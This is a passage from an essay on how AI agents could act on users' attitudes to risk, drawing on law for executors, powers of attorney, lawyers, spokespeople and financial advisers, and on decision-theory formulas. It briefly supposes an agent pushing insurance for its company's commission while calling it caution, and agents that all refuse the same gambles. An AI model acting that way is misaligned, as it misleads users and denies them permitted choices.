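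Courts sometimes let trustees depart from a will's instructions when circumstances change. Joseph Pulitzer's will forbade his trustees to sell their shares in the company that published his newspaper, the *World*. By 1931 the business was losing money, and a New York court let them sell.

An order to keep some shares is also different from an attitude to risk. The speculator might have given it because he loved long odds, because his grandfather founded the company or because he wanted his family to control it. The executor can obey without knowing why. If another company buys the mine for cash six months later, she has no shares left to keep and goes back to investing prudently. Someone who had adopted the speculator's attitude would look for another long shot. The speculator could have prevented this by telling the executor in his will to invest as boldly as he did, but she would then have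 had to work out how bold that was.

The executor's role therefore supports the required view more than the deferential one. Unless the will provides otherwise, she applies an outside standard, adapted to the beneficiaries' needs. She follows the dead man's decisions about who gets what, and any orders about particular assets, but she doesn't normally copy his attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues remark in their third paper that people who act for others usually aren't expected to match the risk attitudes of those they represent. This fits executors well, which makes them a poor example of a proxy.

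### When the principal is still alive

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another to act for her, often in case she later becomes unable to manage her affairs. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006 is a model law that sets out the holder's duties. Under the West Virginia Legislature's version, *§39B-1-114. Agent's duties*, the holder must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. He must also act in good faith and stay within the authority she gave him, and the document can't remove any of these three duties.

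Suppose the speculator had a stroke a year before he died, and his elder daughter took over his finances under a power of attorney. She has heard him say for thirty years that he never sells a mining share in a slump. If he expects her to do the same, she has a good reason to keep the shares, even though a cautious investor would sell. She also expects to inherit half of his money, so she may be tempted to protect it from his gambles. The Act doesn't make her liable merely because she benefits from a decision, provided she acts carefully and in his best interest. But it doesn't let her put her inheritance above his known and reasonable expectations.

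The word "reasonable" limits how far she can go. If the shares were all he had and he needed them to pay for nursing care, expecting her to risk everything might not be reasonable. This resembles the second of Clatterbuck and colleagues' seven arrangements, in which an agent defers to its user but rejects attitudes its developer considers unreasonable.

The duty also refers to what the principal expects of the holder, which may differ from what the principal would have done himself. For instance, someone selling a car for a nervous owner should haggle if he knows the owner expects it, even if the owner would be too nervous to haggle himself. The official comment on the Act, reproduced by the Iowa Legislature, links the duty to substituted judgment, the standard of deciding as the represented person would have decided. In the car example, however, following the owner's expectations works better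 than imitating him.

The comment recommends that principals write down any expectations that might conflict with an objective view of their interests, because relatives may later challenge the holder in court. Holders aren't liable merely because the property lost value, but if they break the rules, they have to restore it to the value it would otherwise have had. The speculator's daughter is therefore fairly safe keeping the shares if she can prove that he expected her to. If she has only her memory of his remarks, she may decide that selling is safer for her, whatever he would have wanted.

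States also differ on what a holder should do when the principal's expectations are unknown. Under the Maine Legislature's *§5-914. Agent's duties*, the holder defers to those expectations when they are known, and otherwise must meet the standards of care for trustees, including the rules on prudent investing.

When the speculator dies, his daughter's power of attorney ends. If she is also his executor, she may have to sell shares that she was right to keep while he was alive. The money was his then, and a bad gamble would mainly have hurt him. Although his attitude to risk hasn't changed, a loss would now hurt his creditors and his other daughter, who never agreed to his way of investing. Under the Texas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2003), a trustee's duty as an investor is likewise to the beneficiaries. Basing the duty on who bears the loss seems sensible, and it means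 that the law of estates is weak evidence against deferring to a living user who gambles with her own money.

### Substituted judgment and best interests

Substituted judgment has a long history in property cases as well as in medicine. Linda Whitton, a law professor who was the reporter for the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, cites an 1816 English case about Whitbread, a man who could no longer manage his affairs. The court increased his niece's allowance from his money. He had left no instructions, but the court reasoned that someone in his position would rather pay than be embarrassed by her poverty.

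The usual alternative is the best-interests standard, which means deciding by what is good for the represented person. Whitton (2013), in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, treats the two standards as parts of one sequence, which she developed with Lawrence Frolik. A decision-maker starts at the top and moves down only when the evidence runs out:

1. Follow the person's specific directions or expressed wishes.
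2. If there are none, decide from the person's general statements, past actions, values and preferences.
3. If those reveal too little, weigh the benefits and burdens for the person, using the views of professionals and people who care about her. This can include effects on others that a reasonable person in her position would consider.
4. If nothing can be learned about what she would want, decide purely by what is good for her.

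The speculator's instruction "never sell the mining shares" belongs at the first step. If he had never given it, his daughter could still reach much the same decision at the second step by inferring what he would want from his forty years of trades. A developer who calibrates an AI agent makes the same kind of inference.

It is less clear that such an inference would satisfy the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which refers to expectations that the holder "actually" knows. Whitton asks whether a principal's general values and preferences are enough or whether the holder needs specific instructions. Her proposed rule for guardians, whom courts appoint to decide for people who can't decide for themselves, covers wishes that the guardian knows or could find out. A guardian therefore couldn't avoid deferring to a bold person by failing to ask about her past.

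In Whitton's example, Douglas, a married man with three adult children, gives his wife very broad powers and writes down almost none of his expectations, because the two have made financial decisions together for years. He names his elder son as her replacement, with narrower powers. The son doesn't know how much help his parents have given each child, and Douglas wants to keep it that way. Because of their shared history, his wife could probably guess what Douglas would do in a situation he never mentioned, but the son would have little basis for a guess. Even close relatives can guess badly, though, as studies of medical decisions have found.

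English law gives best interests more weight. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity must decide in that person's best interests. This includes the holder of a lasting power of attorney, which remains valid after the principal loses capacity. The decision-maker has to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any relevant written statement, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. The speculator's love of risk would therefore count in England, but it wouldn't automatically take priority.

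The difference matters when an English court makes a will for someone who has lost capacity. Before the Mental Capacity Act 2005, judges imagined the actual person having a brief lucid interval and asked what he would have done, given his likes and dislikes. In *Re P* (2009), the High Court held that the Act had replaced this test with one based on the person's best interests. The person's wishes still mattered a great deal, but the judge no longer had to make a choice merely because the person would have made it.

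In practice, American and English law will often lead to the same decision, because acting against a person's lifelong values is rarely good for her. The decisions are most likely to differ when following her known attitude to risk would expose her to serious harm. An American holder of a power of attorney would ask whether the person's expectation was reasonable, while an English one would weigh her attitude against the harm. Neither would have to gamble away the money for her nursing care just because she used to enjoy gambling.

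### Using these rules for software

The Trustee Act's rules on delegating investment are a ready model for instructing a software proxy. Before trustees let someone else manage their investments, they must write a policy statement about how to do it, and the manager must agree in writing to follow it. The trustees must then check that the manager is complying and revise the statement when necessary. They can also give new directions or end the appointment. A user could give an AI agent a similar statement, such as "keep a year's rent in cash and take whatever risks you like with the rest". This would be easier to check than a hidden estimate of the user's risk attitude, though it would cover fewer situations.

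The Uniform Power of Attorney Act also excludes some powers from a general grant because they are too dangerous. Even if a principal authorises a holder to do everything she could do, he can't make gifts or change who receives her life insurance unless she expressly grants those powers. A developer could apply the same rule to an agent with access to a bank account, so that permission to "handle my finances" wouldn't cover lending money to a friend or changing a pension beneficiary.

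Record-keeping is even easier to copy, because software can log every transaction and the reasons for it. Under the Uniform Act, a principal can excuse the holder from keeping records, but the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) makes reasonable records compulsory. A useful record for a proxy would include the options it turned down as well as the payments it made.

Loyalty is harder to secure. A holder of a power of attorney must normally avoid conflicts of interest that would make them less impartial. An AI agent may have no financial interests of its own, but the company that runs it does. If the company earns a commission on travel insurance, for example, its agent could recommend more insurance than the user's attitude to risk justifies and describe the choice as caution on the user's behalf.

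The human rules also rely on penalties that don't work on software. A court can make an executor pay for losses with her own money, but an AI agent has none, so a person or company would have to pay, and which one is a separate legal problem. Good faith is also difficult to apply to software. Under the Uniform Act it means honesty in fact, and Whitton notes that an honest holder can satisfy it even if he is incompetent. That may be an acceptable minimum for a nephew who agreed to help with his uncle's bills, but it is a poor one for a product that handles the savings of thousands of people, because its incompetence could affect all of them at once.

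Executors and guardians need outside standards partly because the people they represent are dead or can no longer decide. Most users of an AI agent, however, can answer a message. If the speculator were alive and well, his agent could ask whether he wanted to keep the mining shares and would not need to guess what a prudent investor would do.

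## Public-relations representatives, lawyers and financial advisers

A spokesperson, lawyer or financial adviser usually works for a client who can answer questions, approve a plan beforehand, complain about it afterwards and hire somebody else. An AI agent's position is therefore more like that of these professionals than that of an executor.

### Speaking for a blunt client

Besides executors, Clatterbuck and colleagues name public-relations representatives as human proxies. In the code in *Ethics for an Evolving Profession*, the Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) asks its members to be faithful advocates for the people they represent, to be truthful with the public and to reveal whose interests they are promoting. In Britain, the Chartered Institute of Public Relations' *Code of Conduct* requires members to deal honestly and fairly with clients and the public. The PRSA code has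 no provision on how much risk a member may take with a client's reputation.

Suppose a restaurant owner, Frank, is famous for insulting his critics. He is on a long flight when a newspaper asks his spokesperson about a former cook's claim that the kitchen serves spoiled fish. The paper goes to press in an hour. Frank would almost certainly call the cook a liar, which might stop the story or bring a lawsuit and a week of headlines. The spokesperson can send the insult under Frank's name, send a polite paragraph about the restaurant's high standards, or reply that Frank is on a flight and will comment when he lands.

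She first has to check whether the fish was fresh, because the PRSA code requires members to investigate whether what they release for a client is true. Until she has checked, she can't call the cook a liar, even if she is sure that Frank would. If delivery records prove that the fish was fresh, but Frank gave her those records in confidence, she still needs his approval to release them, because PRSA tells members never to "act autonomously" with confidential information.

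If the records are already public, the representative only has to decide on the tone. The deferential view seems to imply that the representative should include the insult, because Frank would take that risk. But readers would believe that Frank had called the cook a liar, when Frank hasn't yet heard about the claim. He may also be less predictable than his reputation suggests. Perhaps he has known the cook for twenty years and would hold back.

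The polite paragraph is risky too, because anyone who knows Frank will take sudden good manners as a sign that he is worried. Unless he has already told her she may be as rude as he is, she should probably give the facts about the deliveries in her own name and leave the insult to him. The story may then run without a quotation from Frank, which he may dislike.

Representing a client faithfully matters more when speaking for him than when managing property. If an executor sells shares too cautiously, the heirs lose money, but they can be compensated, and a dollar from a cautious sale buys as much as a dollar from a bold one. But people treat a spokesperson's statement as evidence of what the client thinks and how he will behave next time. If Frank's spokesperson makes him sound timid, the next critic will expect him to back down, and compensating Frank won't change that. An AI assistant that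 negotiates by email can affect its user's reputation in the same way.

An assistant that signs its user's name also raises a disclosure problem that the PRSA code doesn't quite cover. The code targets hidden sponsors, such as a company behind a supposed citizens' campaign. Someone who receives the assistant's email knows whose interests it serves but not that software wrote it. If an employer knew that software had written a demand for a higher salary, she might take it as weaker evidence that the applicant was ready to turn down the job.

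PRSA relies mainly on voluntary compliance and has dropped its emphasis on enforcement, although it can still expel a member after a criminal conviction or government sanction. Its code is therefore better evidence of the profession's ideals than of how spokespeople act under deadline pressure.

### What the client decides and what the lawyer decides

American lawyers work under stricter rules, which most states base on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Rule 1.2 in the Minnesota Legislature's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, which follows the model closely, the client sets the objectives and the lawyer consults her about the means. The client decides whether to settle a civil case. In a criminal case, she decides what to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify. According to the official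 comment, clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on harm to other people.

Attitude to risk isn't on either list, but deciding whether to settle a case is a choice about risk. Suppose an injured cyclist has a 50% chance of winning $150,000 at trial and otherwise gets nothing. Ignoring legal fees, the trial is worth $75,000 on average. The driver's insurer offers $60,000. The cyclist would refuse if she were risk-neutral and might accept if she were cautious. Under Rule 1.2, her lawyer has to follow her decision either way.

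A good reason to leave this choice to the cyclist is that she has only one case. A lawyer who handles a hundred such cases will collect close to the average over the years, so he can reasonably judge each offer by its average. Lawyers also couldn't easily apply a standard attitude to risk to everyone. *Risk Preference Asymmetries* (2009), published in the *Harvard Law Review*, criticises economic models of settlement that treat plaintiffs and defendants alike as risk-neutral or risk-averse, because the evidence suggests that the two sides differ.

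Under the New Hampshire Courts' *Rule 1.4. Client Communications*, which reproduces the Bar Association's comment, the lawyer must promptly tell the cyclist about a settlement offer unless she has already made clear whether it would be acceptable. The rules don't require him to work out how cautious she is. She could say in advance, "Take anything from $60,000." If that is really the least she would accept, it is her certainty equivalent for the trial, the sure amount she values as much as the gamble. The lawyer then needs to know nothing more about her attitude to this one risk.

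But the client's figure tells her lawyer little about what she would accept if circumstances changed. Suppose the judge excludes a document and her chance of winning falls to 30%. The trial is now worth $45,000 on average, and the insurer offers $50,000. A lawyer who stuck to her old figure would refuse money that any cautious or risk-neutral client would want. Under the Minnesota comment, a lawyer may rely on an advance authorisation only while circumstances stay materially the same, and the client can revoke it at any time. An AI agent could follow the same rule if it could recognise a material change.

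Tactics are harder to classify. If a case can end only in a fixed award or nothing, attitude to risk doesn't matter, because cautious and bold clients both want the better chance of winning. Many tactical choices are like this, which is a good reason to leave them to the expert. Others require a choice between a larger award and a better chance of winning. The cyclist's lawyer might ask the jury for the full $150,000, with a 50% chance of success, or for $85,000, with an 80% chance. The smaller claim is worth $68,000 on average, compared with $75,000 for the larger one, but it cuts her chance of getting nothing from 50% to 20%.

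If the lawyer treats this as a point of tactics, he may gamble her money according to his own attitude to risk. Under Rule 1.4, he should explain his general strategy and its prospects, but he usually need not describe it in detail, and during a trial he may have to act first and tell her afterwards. According to the comment in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2*, nobody can always draw a clear line between objectives and means. The New Hampshire Courts' *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* omits the model rule's list of client decisions because a lawyer might wrongly assume the list is complete. The sensible reading is that the client's attitude to risk should govern any choice that changes the spread of results, whether it concerns objectives or means. The lawyer should therefore tell the cyclist about the modest claim before the trial begins.

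The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) supports this reading in an extreme case. Prosecutors charged Robert McCoy with murdering three of his estranged wife's relatives. He insisted that he was innocent and had been out of the state at the time. The evidence against him was strong. His lawyer, Larry English, therefore thought the best way to avoid a death sentence was to admit the killings and argue that McCoy's mental state ruled out first-degree murder. English told the jury that McCoy was the killer, over McCoy's repeated objections. The jury returned three death verdicts.

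The Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. It treated the decision to maintain innocence as a choice of objective rather than strategy, so the choice belonged to McCoy even if English was right about the odds. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, in a passage quoted by the ABA Journal, wrote that a client might see no value in a life behind bars and "prefer to risk death for any hope, however small, of exoneration". That is close to, but not quite, a right to one's own attitude to risk. Ginsburg also suggested that such a client might above all want to avoid the shame of admitting that he had killed members of his family, which would be a preference about results rather than risk.

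McCoy didn't have to prove that he would have done better with the defence he wanted, because the violation was complete once the trial court let English take the decision away from him. This resembles the strict standard that Clatterbuck and colleagues set for proxies, who can fail even when the result is good. But the Court distinguished an earlier case, *Florida v. Nixon*, in which the defendant barely responded when his lawyer proposed admitting guilt and complained only after the trial. Nixon hadn't expressed a choice for his lawyer to override. Many users of AI agents will be in a similar position, since they never tell the agent what risks they would refuse.

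A lawyer can defer to a client's decision while disagreeing with it. The Missouri Courts' *Supreme Court Rules* require independent judgment and candid advice, even when the client won't like it. The cyclist's lawyer should tell her that $60,000 is $15,000 less than her case is worth on average, then accept the offer if she still wants to. A proxy agent could do the same, and it would serve her poorly if it copied her caution so closely that it never mentioned the $15,000 difference.

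### Willing to lose and able to lose

Financial advisers have to ask about risk directly. *2111. Suitability*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. This means considering the customer's age, finances, goals, investment experience and risk tolerance, among other things. The rule doesn't apply where the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest does. That regulation has covered recommendations to ordinary individual investors since 2020. It also requires brokers to consider risk tolerance and forbids them to put their own financial interests ahead of the customer's.

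In its guidance on the suitability rule, FINRA describes risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for a chance of higher returns. A customer can have one without the other. A retired bus driver whose only savings are $80,000 may love a gamble but can't afford to lose half his money. An heiress with $5 million could lose half without changing how she lives, but may hate the thought of it. Only willingness is an attitude to risk in the sense that matters for a proxy agent. Ability, which advisers usually call capacity, depends on income, debts and how soon someone needs the money.

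A recommendation should fit both the client's risk tolerance and their ability to bear losses, so the lower limit decides. The heiress gets a cautious portfolio because she wants one, and the bus driver gets one because he can't afford large losses. The adviser therefore always follows a client's caution, but follows boldness only as far as the client can afford it. The EU directive MiFID II lists risk tolerance and ability to bear losses separately and requires advice to fit both. It also bars a firm from recommending anything until it has the information it needs about the client. FINRA allows gaps if the broker knows enough to judge that the investment is suitable, but doesn't let him fill them with his own assumptions.

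Brokers mostly learn how willing a client is to take risk by asking. FINRA generally lets them rely on the answers unless there are warning signs, such as confusing questions or a customer who seems to be in mental decline. That is a low standard of evidence for a product that is supposed to match someone's attitude to risk. The standard is workable partly because advisers usually offer only a few broad portfolios, so a small error in measuring a client's attitude often doesn't change what she buys.

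### A saver with two kinds of caution

Charles Schwab's three model portfolios can be used to quantify the conflict between a saver's caution about yearly losses and her caution about old age. Suppose a 35-year-old hates losing money in any year. She has $50,000 and would feel secure if it grew to $700,000 by the time she retires at 65.

The first four rows of the table give Schwab's figures for 1970 to 2014. The last two are rough estimates for this saver. They assume that each year's return is independent of the others and follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of growth) with the average and volatility in the table. They leave out inflation, fees and further saving.

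| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Annualised return | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | 9.1% | 15.6% | 20.5% |
| Largest loss | 14.0% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Chance of losing money in a given year | 18% | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of reaching $700,000 in 30 years | 25% | 53% | 59% |

Caution will lead her to choose the conservative portfolio every time if she thinks about one year at a time, but to reject it if she thinks about retirement. For retirement it is the worst of the three, because it leaves her with a 75% chance of missing her target. The moderate portfolio gives her most of the improvement in her chance of reaching the target. The aggressive one adds only six percentage points more and exposes her to much larger losses along the way.

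Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that an adviser in this position has to choose which attitude to defer to. FINRA's guidance leaves more of that choice to the customer. If her objectives seem inconsistent, the firm should clarify what she intends and, if necessary, reconcile them. It could show her the last two rows and ask which matters more. She could also divide her savings between two accounts with different risk profiles, one that she checks every month and one for retirement. However, the firm may not use one account's profile to justify a recommendation for the other.

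She may still insist that every investment be safe. The broker then can't defend a risky recommendation on the ground that it suits her savings as a whole. Following her short-term caution seems right if she has seen what it is likely to cost her, but is much harder to defend if nobody has told her. An AI agent trained only on her past trades could easily miss her caution about retirement, since she has never had to choose between that and her short-term caution.

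### The three roles compared

| Role | What the representative takes from the client | What an outside standard sets | When the representative may refuse or resign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson | Views, interests and manner of speaking | Truthfulness, confidentiality and disclosure of whom she speaks for | Should decline clients who insist on a breach of the code |
| Lawyer | Objectives, and decisions on settlement, plea, jury trial and testimony | Competence, candid advice and no help with crime or fraud | May withdraw over a fundamental disagreement; must stop helping with a fraud |
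| Financial adviser | Goals and willingness to lose money | Capacity for loss and a reasonable basis for each recommendation | May decline to carry out a plan he thinks reckless, or end the relationship |

The financial adviser comes closest to copying a client's attitude to risk, because he records it and applies it to later recommendations. The lawyer and the spokesperson mostly don't have to copy it, because they ask the client about each important gamble. Asking also changes who is responsible for the decision. FINRA's suitability rule covers only what a broker recommends, so a customer who orders a reckless investment against his advice has made her own choice. But FINRA and the SEC have held that a broker who trades for a customer without telling her has implicitly recommended the trade. By that reasoning, a personal AI agent that invests without asking would have to meet an adviser's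 standard, however closely it imitated its user.

Human representatives can also leave. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help him do it. This freedom does the client little harm as long as he can find a bolder adviser. If a few companies supplied almost everyone's AI agents and all those agents refused the same gambles, he would have to place the order himself.

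## Writing a risk attitude as a formula

The injured cyclist was willing to settle for $60,000 when she had a 50% chance of winning $150,000. When her chance fell to 30%, her lawyer had to ask her again. An AI agent that makes many small decisions a day can't keep asking, but it can use a formula to work out what its user would accept for one gamble from her answer about another. In one simple formula, a chance p of winning a prize is worth p^k times the prize, where k is a number that describes the person's attitude to risk. The cyclist's $60,000 is 0.4 of the prize, so 0.5^k = 0.4 and her k is about 1.32. A 30% chance of $150,000 is then worth about $30,500 to her, and an agent could accept the insurer's new offer of $50,000 without asking.

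A different formula might give the same answer for the first trial but a different one for the next gamble, so the designer's choice of formula matters. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* distinguishes three ways to represent a person's caution: in the utility of each result, in a separate function that weights the probabilities, or in a value placed on chances or on riskiness itself. The designer also has to decide whether to count results as total wealth or as gains and losses, and how many numbers to estimate for each user.

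### Curved utility

Economists usually store caution in the utility function, which converts amounts of money into units of value. If the function flattens as the amount rises, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and a person who maximises expected utility will give up some average payoff for safety. Suppose the utility of an amount is its square root. An even chance of $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 5 (half of 10), so it is worth a certain $25. A straight line makes the person risk-neutral, and a curve that steepens makes her risk-seeking. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, use a common family of curves for gains:

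u(z) = (z^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here z is the amount won. The person is risk-neutral at η = 0 and more cautious as η rises. Setting η = 0.5 leads to the same choices as the square root. The designer has to estimate only η.

But the curve then has to represent both what the person values and how she feels about risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues add a third diner, Tate, who is risk-neutral but dislikes the food at Restaurant A. Tate and Kate might assign the same utilities to the two restaurants and both book at B. An agent that stored only those utilities couldn't predict that Tate would gladly gamble on a table somewhere with better food.

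Small bets are also hard to model with a utility function. Consider a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100, for an average gain of $50. Someone with a logarithmic utility function would turn it down only if everything she owned was worth less than $200. A more sharply curved function can make a richer person refuse, but it implies absurd choices about larger bets. Suppose she is indifferent between taking and refusing the coin flip, and has an exponential utility function, which makes her equally cautious at every level of wealth. She would then refuse an even chance of losing $145 or winning a billion dollars.

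### Risk-weighted expected utility

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility leaves the utility function to measure value and adds a risk function, r, for the weight a person gives to better results. The calculation starts from the worst result, which she is certain to get at least. It then adds each step up to a better result, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. For a gamble with two results, where p is the probability of the better one:

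REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A convenient alternative is r(p) = p^k, which leaves only k to estimate. If each dollar matters equally, the coin bet is worth −100 + 0.5^k × 300, which is 50 at k = 1 and −25 at k = 2. The bet breaks even when 0.5^k equals one third, so she refuses it once k exceeds about 1.58.

A k above 1 therefore means risk aversion, and a k below 1 means risk seeking. One sentence in the appendix by Clatterbuck and colleagues reverses this, although their example squares the probability and correctly arrives at −25. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) correctly states that a risk-averse person gives an uncertain event less weight than its probability.

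Setting k = 2 values the gamble as if you flipped the coin twice and kept the worse result. You win 200 only if both flips go your way, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100 = −25. For any whole number k, the gamble's value is the average result if you keep the worst of k independent tries. A developer could explain the setting to a user this way without mentioning exponents.

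A single choice usually gives only a limit on k. Kate's booking at Restaurant B implies a k above about 1.14, and a patient who chooses the certain loss of two years has a k above about 1.12. The cyclist's answer was more informative because she named the exact amount at which she was indifferent. Even that doesn't show which formula describes her, because a utility function that raises money to the power 1/k gives the same value as r(p) = p^k for every gamble between a prize and nothing.

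The two formulas give different values when the person would receive something even if they lost. Suppose the cyclist is sure to get $50,000 and has an even chance of winning a further $150,000 at trial. With k = 1.32, her position is worth $110,000 under the risk function and about $119,000 under the matching curved utility function. An agent that used the wrong formula could turn down a fair settlement or accept a poor one.

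### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that no curved utility function can explain. The first is between a certain $1 million and a bet with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

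Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the sure million must have

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

which simplifies to 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). Her second choice requires

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

which simplifies to 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1). The two conditions contradict each other whatever the shape of the curve.

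The risk function removes the contradiction, even if utility equals the amount of money. The table gives the value of each option in millions of dollars.

| Option | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure $1 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed bet | 1.39 | 1.020 | 0.974 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 | 0.0013 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.50 | 0.0500 | 0.0050 |

At k = 3, the mixed bet is worth 0.99³ × 1 for the 99% chance of at least $1 million, plus 0.1³ × 4 for the 10% chance of $4 million more. The total is 0.974, less than the sure million's value of 1, so the person takes the sure million. She still prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, which completes the common pattern. At k = 2 she would take the mixed bet, so she wouldn't show the pattern. It appears for any k between about 2.25 and 16.9.

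Those are high values. At k = 2.25, the cyclist would accept about $31,500 to give up a trial worth $75,000 on average. Many people who make the Allais choices are probably less cautious than that about an ordinary gamble. If so, a single power of p is too simple a risk function for them. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* also cites work questioning whether Buchak's theory can accommodate the Allais choices at all.

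### Prospect theory and weighted-linear utility

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose, rationally or not. In their theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, and people act as if the probabilities differed from the stated ones.

If losses count λ times as much as gains, and nothing else is distorted, the coin bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × λ × 100. The person refuses it when λ is above 2. Suppose someone then gives her $100 and offers to swap it for an even chance of $300 or nothing. Every possible outcome is now $100 higher than in the original choice. Under Buchak's theory, if each dollar matters equally, the extra $100 makes no difference, and she still refuses if her k is above 1.58. Under prospect theory, her choice depends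 on whether she already thinks of the $100 as hers. If she doesn't, the swap involves no losses and she takes it.

People do respond to such differences in wording. In an experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, but when they described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. An agent that copied this tendency might buy a different ticket depending on whether the airline advertised a discount for travelling light or a surcharge for luggage, and I doubt many travellers would want that.

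Andrews and colleagues use a standard formula for the distorted probabilities:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a 1% chance counts as about 9% and a 99% chance as about 91%. Someone with these weights would pay $2 for a 1% chance of $100, even though the average payout is $1. She would also pay $20 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000, even though the average loss is $10.

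Weighted-linear utility, which Bottomley and Williamson defended in 2023 as an alternative to Buchak's theory, attaches the extra weight to results instead of probabilities. Each result x gets a weight w(x) that falls as x rises, and the gamble is worth the weighted average:

WLU = sum of p × w(x) × u(x), divided by the sum of p × w(x)

Their working example for money is w(x) = 1 / (1 + the fourth root of x). If utility equals the amount of money, an even chance of $16 or nothing is worth $4, half its average, while an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth about $833, a sixth of its average. Caution therefore grows with the stakes, whereas with r(p) = p^k both gambles would be worth the same fraction of their averages. The example also produces the Allais pattern.

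| Formula | What represents caution | Numbers to estimate for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Flattening of the utility curve | 1 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, r(p) = p^k | k | 1, or 2 with a curved utility function |
| Weighted-linear utility | How fast the weights fall | 1, or 2 with a curved utility function |
| Prospect theory | Curves for gains and losses, and distorted probabilities | 4, or 5 with a separate weight for losses |

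Prospect theory also needs a reference point for every choice, which the designer can't estimate once and store.

### The case against fixing one theory

Clatterbuck and colleagues would not build an agent that treats any of these formulas as the true description of its user. Experiments have given strong evidence against plain expected utility, but economists haven't agreed on a replacement. Some studies favour prospect theory, others favour the family of theories that includes Buchak's, and others cast doubt on that family. People also differ in which theory fits them best, even when doing the same task.

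A designer could handle that by finding the theory that fits each user and then estimating its parameters. But Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that one person sticks to one theory. Their example is someone who buys both lottery tickets and insurance, which a utility function that only flattens or only steepens can't explain. They expect machine learning to do better by inferring each user's preferences without choosing a theory in advance.

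The lottery example is weaker than it looks. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) explains that rank-dependent utility, the family that includes Buchak's theory, can accommodate a person who both gambles and insures. The person who paid $2 for the ticket and $20 for the insurance used one fixed set of weights. The example does rule out r(p) = p^k with k above 1, because that formula makes a small chance of a prize count for even less. The evidence that people differ from one another is harder to answer.

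### Formulas against learned models

A learned model can fit almost any pattern, so with little data it tends to overfit, meaning that it learns patterns that appear in its sample only by chance. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a 2015 contest to predict choices between gambles. Researchers had only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, and psychological models tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning.

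*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger contest, with 210 training problems and 20 entries. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, and a purely behavioural model came second. The winner combined machine learning with BEAST, a model in which people compare options by their average payoffs and by a few imagined outcomes, some of them pessimistic. BEAST has neither a curved utility function nor a formula for distorting probabilities, so its success is also a reason not to treat prospect theory as settled.

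Learned models improve with more data, but the source of the data also matters. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* describes a large study of choices13k, a collection of online choices covering more than 13,000 problems. The best model in that study mixed existing theories and changed its formula with the details of each gamble. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks trained on this collection predicted laboratory choices less well, and that networks trained on laboratory choices predicted the online ones less well. One network's error was about five times as large on the online problems as on new laboratory ones. Random guessing and other noise in the online answers explained more than half of the discrepancy. A personal agent could likewise mistake its user's hurried clicks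 for a taste for risk.

The strongest evidence for formulas comes from applying them to unfamiliar gambles. Andrews and colleagues collected the certainty equivalents that people in 44 groups gave for simple lotteries. When they trained and tested models on the same group, two learned models beat both expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% larger than that of a random forest, a standard learning method. When they trained on one group and tested on another, the learned models sometimes failed badly. At the 95th percentile, the random forest's error was 6.42 times the best achievable, compared with 2.62 times for prospect theory.

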